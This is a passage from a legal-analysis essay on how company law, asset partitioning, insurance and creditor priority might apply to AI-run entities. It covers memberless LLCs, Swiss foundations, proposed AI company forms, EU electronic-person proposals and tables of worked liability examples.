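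The example is persuasive about neighbours, but they have no money at stake. An unpaid supplier or a creditor of the founder is more likely to challenge the LLC's existence. The supplier might argue that the LLC ended when its last member left, and that whoever kept the business going is personally liable for its debts. A court would then have a practical reason to decide whether the LLC still existed.

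Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objects that such companies are dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki wrote that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. Bayern's 2019 paper leaves the overall benefits and dangers for another time, but partly answers the objection. Bayern argues that governments can still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company, and that they should respond to the harm it does rather than to its lack of members. Bayern also points out that people have abused ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason.

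However, the same paper argues that courts could hardly stop the technique even if they wanted to. Operating agreements are private, outsiders would have trouble discovering that a company has no members, and a dishonest founder could invent a member. If that is right, regulators would also have trouble finding these companies before they cause harm. Bayern has a good case that the statutes allow the technique, but this part of the argument makes LoPucki's worry more serious.

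### Swiss law and other systems

The technique depends on how little American LLC law requires. Häusermann finds in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* that it would fail under Swiss law. Every Swiss private company needs a supreme governing body made up of humans, and neither stock corporations nor limited liability companies may be memberless. Software could manage the business day to day, but directors who left everything to it might be liable for its decisions as if they had made them.

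Häusermann suggests a nonprofit foundation instead. A Swiss foundation never has members and could own the software and run it for a stated purpose, such as preserving a public archive. It would need a board of human trustees, normally at least three, and a government authority would supervise it permanently. A foundation that ran software only for the software's own sake might be unlawful because it would have no beneficiaries. Häusermann also doubts that many people would want ownerless companies, since people who pay for a business usually want a say in it.

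Bayern, Häusermann and colleagues found possible but less stable routes elsewhere. The prevailing view in Germany is that a company can exist without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. In the United Kingdom, both members of a limited liability partnership could leave at the same time, and no rule would automatically close it. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually remove it from the register for failing to file accounts that a member has to sign.

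### Courts and legislatures since then

No American court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software. *Chancery Explains 21 Reasons Why an LLC Is Not Purely a Creature* (2026) reports that a Delaware court, in *Hassanein v. NTO Fund I* (August 2026), listed more than 21 reasons why an LLC is not purely a creature of contract. The case did not concern software or missing members, but a sceptical judge could cite it to limit the freedom to write any operating agreement one likes, on which Bayern relies heavily.

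Idaho legislated against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's legislature passed a bill against it in 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Idaho and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. These laws probably do not cover Bayern's technique, which only requires the state to recognize an LLC, but a judge could cite them as evidence that the state's policy is against the technique.

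The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closer to blocking the technique. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. According to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*, it would also deny them legal rights as managers or property owners. The property rule would not stop the technique, because the LLC owns the property. The rule on managers might stop it if a court decided that software making all of a company's decisions was in substance its manager. Even then, a founder could try forming the company in another state. The bill was still pending in June 2026.

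Delaware is considering a form of company that software would openly manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that could own property, take on obligations and appear in court. Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Unlike Bayern's LLC, the company would have one member, who would have to keep it adequately capitalized or lose limited liability. The company would also have to log its activities and tell counterparties that it is part of a test. Officials could suspend it, and the programme would end after 30 months. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

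*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a register that would treat AI systems as legal objects and link each one to at least one identified legal person. An agent without an accountable owner could not be registered. A zero-member LLC might get around this, since an LLC is itself a legal person and could be named as the owner of the software that runs it. To prevent this, the register would have to trace ownership back to a human being.

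### What happens to the partition when nobody owns the company

Hansmann and Kraakman's theory concerns firms with owners or beneficiaries, so its implications for a zero-member LLC are my own inference. Such a company has no owners who could withdraw money or force a sale, no owners' creditors for affirmative partitioning to keep out, and no owners for limited liability to protect. In these respects it resembles a nonprofit, which is a super-strong entity, more than a business corporation. Bayern also compared it in 2014 to a nonprofit that needs very little human oversight.

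A memberless LLC only partly resembles a nonprofit, because the people who control a nonprofit may not take its profits, while an LLC's operating agreement can send profits to anyone. Bayern's 2019 paper describes hypothetical beneficiaries who receive money like shareholders but have no vote. Those beneficiaries would have personal creditors, so entity shielding would matter again. It would also matter in fallback arrangements such as two LLCs that own each other, where the creditors of one could pursue its interest in the other.

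The founder may also keep a claim by accident. The uniform act divides distributions among current and former members unless the operating agreement changes this. A founder who has left can therefore still share in the company's money, and the founder's creditors can pursue that share.

Removing the founder's share can also harm the founder's personal creditors. Suppose a founder has assets of 100 and personal debts of 90, and transfers 50 to an LLC. While the founder remains a member, the creditors can pursue the remaining 50 and the founder's interest in the company, which is worth roughly another 50. If the founder then leaves with no right to payments, the creditors have only 50 to cover debts of 90. Hansmann and Kraakman's point that the owner's shares rise in value to match the assets transferred does not help these creditors, because the founder has given up the ownership interest.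 To recover the rest, they would have to ask a court to undo the transfer as a fraudulent conveyance.

Founders who leave the company also remain liable for their own wrongs. Limited liability does not protect members from claims of personal negligence, so someone who sets up a fleet of unsafe delivery drones could still owe damages to a person the drones hit. Bayern suggests that future statutes might encourage developers to use an LLC by treating harm done by the software as the company's wrong alone. That would extend limited liability for torts, the part of company law that Hansmann and Kraakman find hardest to defend.

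Another difficulty is that a zero-member LLC has no owners left to amend its operating agreement, whereas ordinary owners can change theirs if they all consent. A bad instruction to the software could therefore remain in force until the money runs out. Hansmann and Kraakman note in footnote 77 of their 2000 article that the law disfavors terms that nobody can amend.

The founder could reduce this risk by having the operating agreement require an outsider's approval for amendments, which the uniform act allows. But an outsider who could rewrite the agreement freely could also redirect the assets, and the software would again depend on a human. If the founder let the software amend the agreement instead, a supplier could not rely on any limit the agreement placed on the software.

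Charities have a similar problem when a donor's instructions are no longer useful, and courts can revise the purposes of a charitable trust under a doctrine called *cy pres*. A court might claim a comparable power over a memberless LLC, particularly in Delaware after *Hassanein*. The company could then survive, but the founder could no longer be sure that the software would keep control of it.

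## Would assets set aside for an AI protect its creditors and victims?

If assets were set aside for an AI, entity shielding would leave more of them for people with claims against the AI, but limited liability would make those people bear any losses the assets could not cover. A law can provide entity shielding without limited liability, as partnership law does.

Suppose an AI-run company with $1 million in assets causes $50 million of harm. Its owner has $10 million in personal assets and owes $8 million to personal creditors.

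| Rule | Victims recover |
|---|---|
| No partition | $9.5 million |
| Entity shielding only | $9.6 million |
| Entity shielding and limited liability | $1 million |

With entity shielding but no limited liability, the victims take the company's $1 million, then share the owner's $10 million with the personal creditors in proportion to what each group is still owed. Shielding gains the victims only about $0.1 million, while limited liability costs them $8.6 million.

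Shielding makes a much larger difference for ordinary business debts. If the company owes a supplier $1 million and the owner has lost everything else, the supplier recovers the full $1 million with shielding and about $110,000 without it.

Discussions of AI personhood often treat the two rules as one. *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1*, a forum post, quotes a suggestion that an AI is on its way to full legal personality once the people behind it are liable only for the resources they have committed to it. That makes limited liability the test of personhood, which an ordinary partnership would fail because its partners are personally liable for its debts.

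### The digital peculium

*Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), by the law professor Ugo Pagallo, mentions modern versions of the *peculium*, the fund that a Roman slave managed, among the options for robots. In a "digital peculium", the owner would set aside a sum for the AI to trade with. People who contracted with the AI could make claims against that sum, and the owner would owe nothing more. This would appeal to owners because a trading program that performed badly could not bankrupt them.

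The Roman fund is a poor model for protecting the AI's creditors, because it seems to have had limited liability without entity shielding. Copying it exactly would cap what the AI's suppliers could collect and still make them share the fund with the owner's credit card company. A modern statute would have to add entity shielding. It should also keep the Roman rule that made the master liable for anything already taken out of the fund. Otherwise, an owner could empty the fund when a large claim was coming.

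A digital peculium protects contract creditors better than accident victims. A supplier can check the fund's balance before signing a contract, especially if the law requires owners to publish it, but someone hit by a delivery robot has no chance to do so before the accident.

Pagallo argues that lawmakers can give robots capital, registration or insurance without making them legal persons. This is right if personhood means a status like a human being's, which is what Pagallo mainly argues against. But a fund that had entity shielding and contracted through a manager would be a legal entity in Hansmann and Kraakman's sense, whatever the statute called it.

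### A company that cannot pay

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) warn in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that an AI with legal personhood but no money would be judgment-proof, so victims who sued it would have "empty remedies". The companies that profited from the AI might escape liability and lose a reason to make it safe. Their warning is about today's systems, and they are more open to personhood for future ones. They also accept that mandatory insurance or human oversight could reduce the danger.

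The incentive is worse if personhood depends on how capable the AI is. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, another forum post, criticizes a sliding scale under which a more capable AI would shield its developer from more liability. Developers would then have a reason to release highly autonomous systems sooner.

Giving the AI money solves this only if the amount is large compared with the harm the AI might do. Suppose the company with $1 million earns $0.3 million from an activity that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $0.5 million, more than the activity earns. But the company can lose only its $1 million, so it expects to pay $0.01 million. A precaution costing $0.2 million would cut the chance of an accident to 0.1 percent and the expected harm to $0.05 million.

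| | Uninsured company's expected profit | Expected profit with full, fairly priced insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $0.29 million | −$0.2 million |
| Precaution | $0.099 million | $0.05 million |

An uninsured company skips the precaution because it would spend $0.2 million to save $0.009 million. If the law requires it to buy full insurance at a price that reflects the risk, the precaution lowers its premium from $0.5 million to $0.05 million. The company then takes the precaution and still makes a small profit.

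Removing limited liability might not have the same effect. The precaution pays for itself only if an accident would cost the company and its owner more than about $22 million. Even with the owner's $10 million at risk, they could lose at most $11 million, so they would still skip the precaution. Victims would recover more after an accident, but accidents would be just as likely. Limited liability in tort, which Hansmann and Kraakman object to, is therefore only part of the problem when the possible harm is much larger than the owners' assets.

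Insurance works in the example because the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Hedemann (2026), writing for the insurer Ergo, says data from robots and autonomous vehicles can help insurers assess risks and investigate claims. An insurer without such data might charge $0.5 million whether or not the company took the precaution, and the company would close even though it could have operated safely.

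The cover must also be large enough, and insurers may be unwilling to sell it for harms they have never seen. Ordinary liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured intended, so the law would have to settle how this exclusion applies when an AI planned the harmful act and no human knew about it.

### What the European Union considered, and what it did

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for harm caused by robots. One was compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would buy as drivers do. Another was a compensation fund for cases that insurance did not cover. The best-known idea was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament did not say where an electronic person would get the money.

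The resolution also suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a compensation fund might receive limited liability in return. This would be good for victims only if the fund could pay their claims in full. Even then, it could be bad for safety, depending on how the fund sets contributions.

A fund that covers whatever a company cannot pay itself would compensate victims but leave companies with almost no financial reason to be careful. Suppose 100 companies like the one in the example pay equal levies into such a fund. If one company spends $200,000 on the precaution, the fund's expected costs fall by $441,000, but that company's levy falls by only about $4,400. Its own expected payments fall by $9,000, so it saves about $13,400 in total. If all 100 companies took the precaution, each would expect to make $50,000 after the levy, but a company that then dropped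 it would expect to make about $237,000.

Charging riskier companies more would restore the incentive, but the fund would need the same information a good insurer needs. A regulator could instead require the precaution directly. Reclaiming the money from a careless company after an accident would not help much, because the company has only $1 million.

The European Union did not create electronic persons. In 2020, the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, attributes the proposal's failure to its broad scope, weak safeguards for accountability, industry opposition and a lack of practical detail. Critics had particularly feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability.

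The EU extended product liability instead. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defects cause, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission had also proposed a directive to help victims of AI prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

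Under the new rules, a victim has a claim against all of the manufacturer's assets, with no separate fund for each AI. A small manufacturer may still be unable to pay. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, but it does not require these schemes or require manufacturers to carry insurance.

Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, had recommended roughly this approach. *Robot Liability* (2018), Wagner's summary of a longer paper, argues that electronic persons would shift the cost of accidents from the manufacturers who design the algorithms to the users. In the worked example, the user would pay for a precaution that only the manufacturer can take. The objection is weaker if premiums vary by model, because buyers would then have a reason to choose safer robots and manufacturers a reason to build them.

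Wagner sees a possible role for electronic persons if people start to combine hardware and software from different companies, because a victim might be unable to work out whose fault an accident was. The electronic person would be a single defendant with liability insurance, and its insurer would pay the victim and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This partition would make claiming easier but would not limit what a negligent manufacturer eventually pays. Wagner (2019) also notes in *Robot, Inc* that it may become harder to tell products from services, a distinction on which product liability depends.

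### Companies with human owners and AI managers

Some newer proposals would have an AI run a company but keep a human involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. The owners would supply its assets, and anyone with a claim against the A-corp could sue it in its own name. Arbel and colleagues expect owners to want a partition to protect themselves, since few people would give an AI agent unlimited access to their bank accounts.

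Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for an A-corp's owners by default, for two reasons. First, the owners would still lose their stake, and existing law would often make them liable for more. Owners remain liable for their own negligence and for wrongs they order, and courts can pierce the corporate veil if an A-corp has too little capital. Second, they argue that making a human pay would deter nothing if no human could practicably have prevented the harm.

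This leaves out the decisions that owners make before anything goes wrong. An owner who cannot supervise an AI's individual actions still chooses whether to run the A-corp, what business it is in and how much money to put into it. In the worked example, an owner who had to pay for the harm would have enough reason to stop if they knew that the expected harm exceeded the earnings, even if they did not understand how the AI might cause it.

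Veil-piercing is also unreliable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs sued the owner personally. The state's highest court held that low capital and low insurance were not enough to make the owner pay. An owner of A-corps could divide a risky business in the same way. A related worry is that AIs might create a new A-corp for every task. Arbel and colleagues reply that each one would be costly to register and capitalize, but such costs did not deter the taxi owner from using ten corporations.

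The other reason for limited liability is that it would encourage people to use A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to operate through one, partly because accident victims cannot choose whom they deal with. Once A-corps became compulsory, this reason would no longer apply. Victims could use the registration to find out whom to sue, but the A-corp might still be unable to pay. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept more veil-piercing or even unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

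They also want the A-corp's assets to influence the AIs that run it. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it should avoid actions that could lead a court to take them. But an AI that cares only about the A-corp's $1 million has the same incentive as the uninsured company to skip the precaution. It would take the precaution if losing the A-corp mattered to it as much as losing about $22 million, which is possible if it has no other way to hold property or buy computing power. The threat of losing assets would then deter the AI more than its owner, but it would still not compensate the victims.

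An owner can also remove the assets. Arbel and colleagues note that if an AI's goals diverge from its owner's, the owner might take everything out as dividends and wind up the A-corp. Later creditors would have to rely on fraudulent conveyance law, which is usually slow and uncertain.

Brensing proposes two companies instead of one. An operating company, run day to day by an AI, would hold assets and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company, could veto its decisions or shut it down, and would bear "ultimate legal liability". A pilot in Cyprus is under development.

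A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so this promise would mean little unless the holding company guaranteed those debts and had money of its own to pay them. Brensing relies on veil-piercing to reach the humans behind the holding company, which leaves victims with the same difficulty as in *Walkovszky*. Half of the operating company's net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, and the company would keep the other half for stability and to expand its capabilities. Creditors could claim on the retained half until the company spent it, but neither half is set aside for people the AI injures.

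### When the AI leaves the company's pool

Robert Rhee, a professor of business law, uses partitioning to argue for AI managers that are legal persons separate from the firms they run. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) would allow them only in private firms that are not corporations. When a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors can take an AI that it owns, but an AI that is a separate person can move to another firm and keep working.

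Rhee argues that separate personhood would also reduce investors' liability. When a firm owns the AI that runs it, some human retains control and may be liable for what the AI does. If the AI were a legal person, it would be liable for its own conduct, and the firm would no longer need human managers who could face claims of their own.

Some of these advantages for investors would leave the firm's creditors worse off. Creditors could no longer seize the AI, which might be the firm's most valuable asset, and an AI that might own nothing would replace the human managers they could have sued. Victims could still sue the firm for its manager's wrongs, but they could recover only what the firm had left. Rhee concedes in a footnote that an AI person would not have capital in the way firms do, so the law would have to fund its liabilities some other way. The case for AI managers depends heavily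 on that funding, because without it separate personhood would mostly shift losses from investors to other people.

### Lenders who rank ahead of victims

Even a well-funded company may have little left for the people it injures. Suppose a bank has lent the company in the example $800,000, secured on everything the company owns. After the accident, the bank takes $800,000 of the $1 million, and the victims share the remaining $200,000 with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Entity shielding does not help the victims here, because it protects the company's assets from the owner's creditors, and the bank is a creditor of the company itself. The bank also has little reason to care how dangerous the company's activity is, since it gets its money back even if there is an accident.

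The law could prevent this by requiring the company to put money in a trust for victims, or by giving victims first claim on its assets. Liability insurance has a similar effect, because the insurer's payment normally goes to the victims and not to the bank.

Victims' priority matters most if the AI has no owner. Hansmann and Kraakman could rank tort victims behind lenders because their proposal let the victims pursue shareholders, but a zero-member LLC has no owners to pursue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. It suggests that a court could seize the AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software, much as maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach.

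Under American maritime law, someone whose property a ship damages in a collision generally has a claim on the ship that ranks ahead of its mortgage, even if the lender registered the mortgage earlier. Lenders therefore have a reason to insist that the ship is insured. If people injured by an AI had the same priority, a bank would have a reason to check the company's precautions before lending. However, $1 million would still cover only a fiftieth of the harm in the example.
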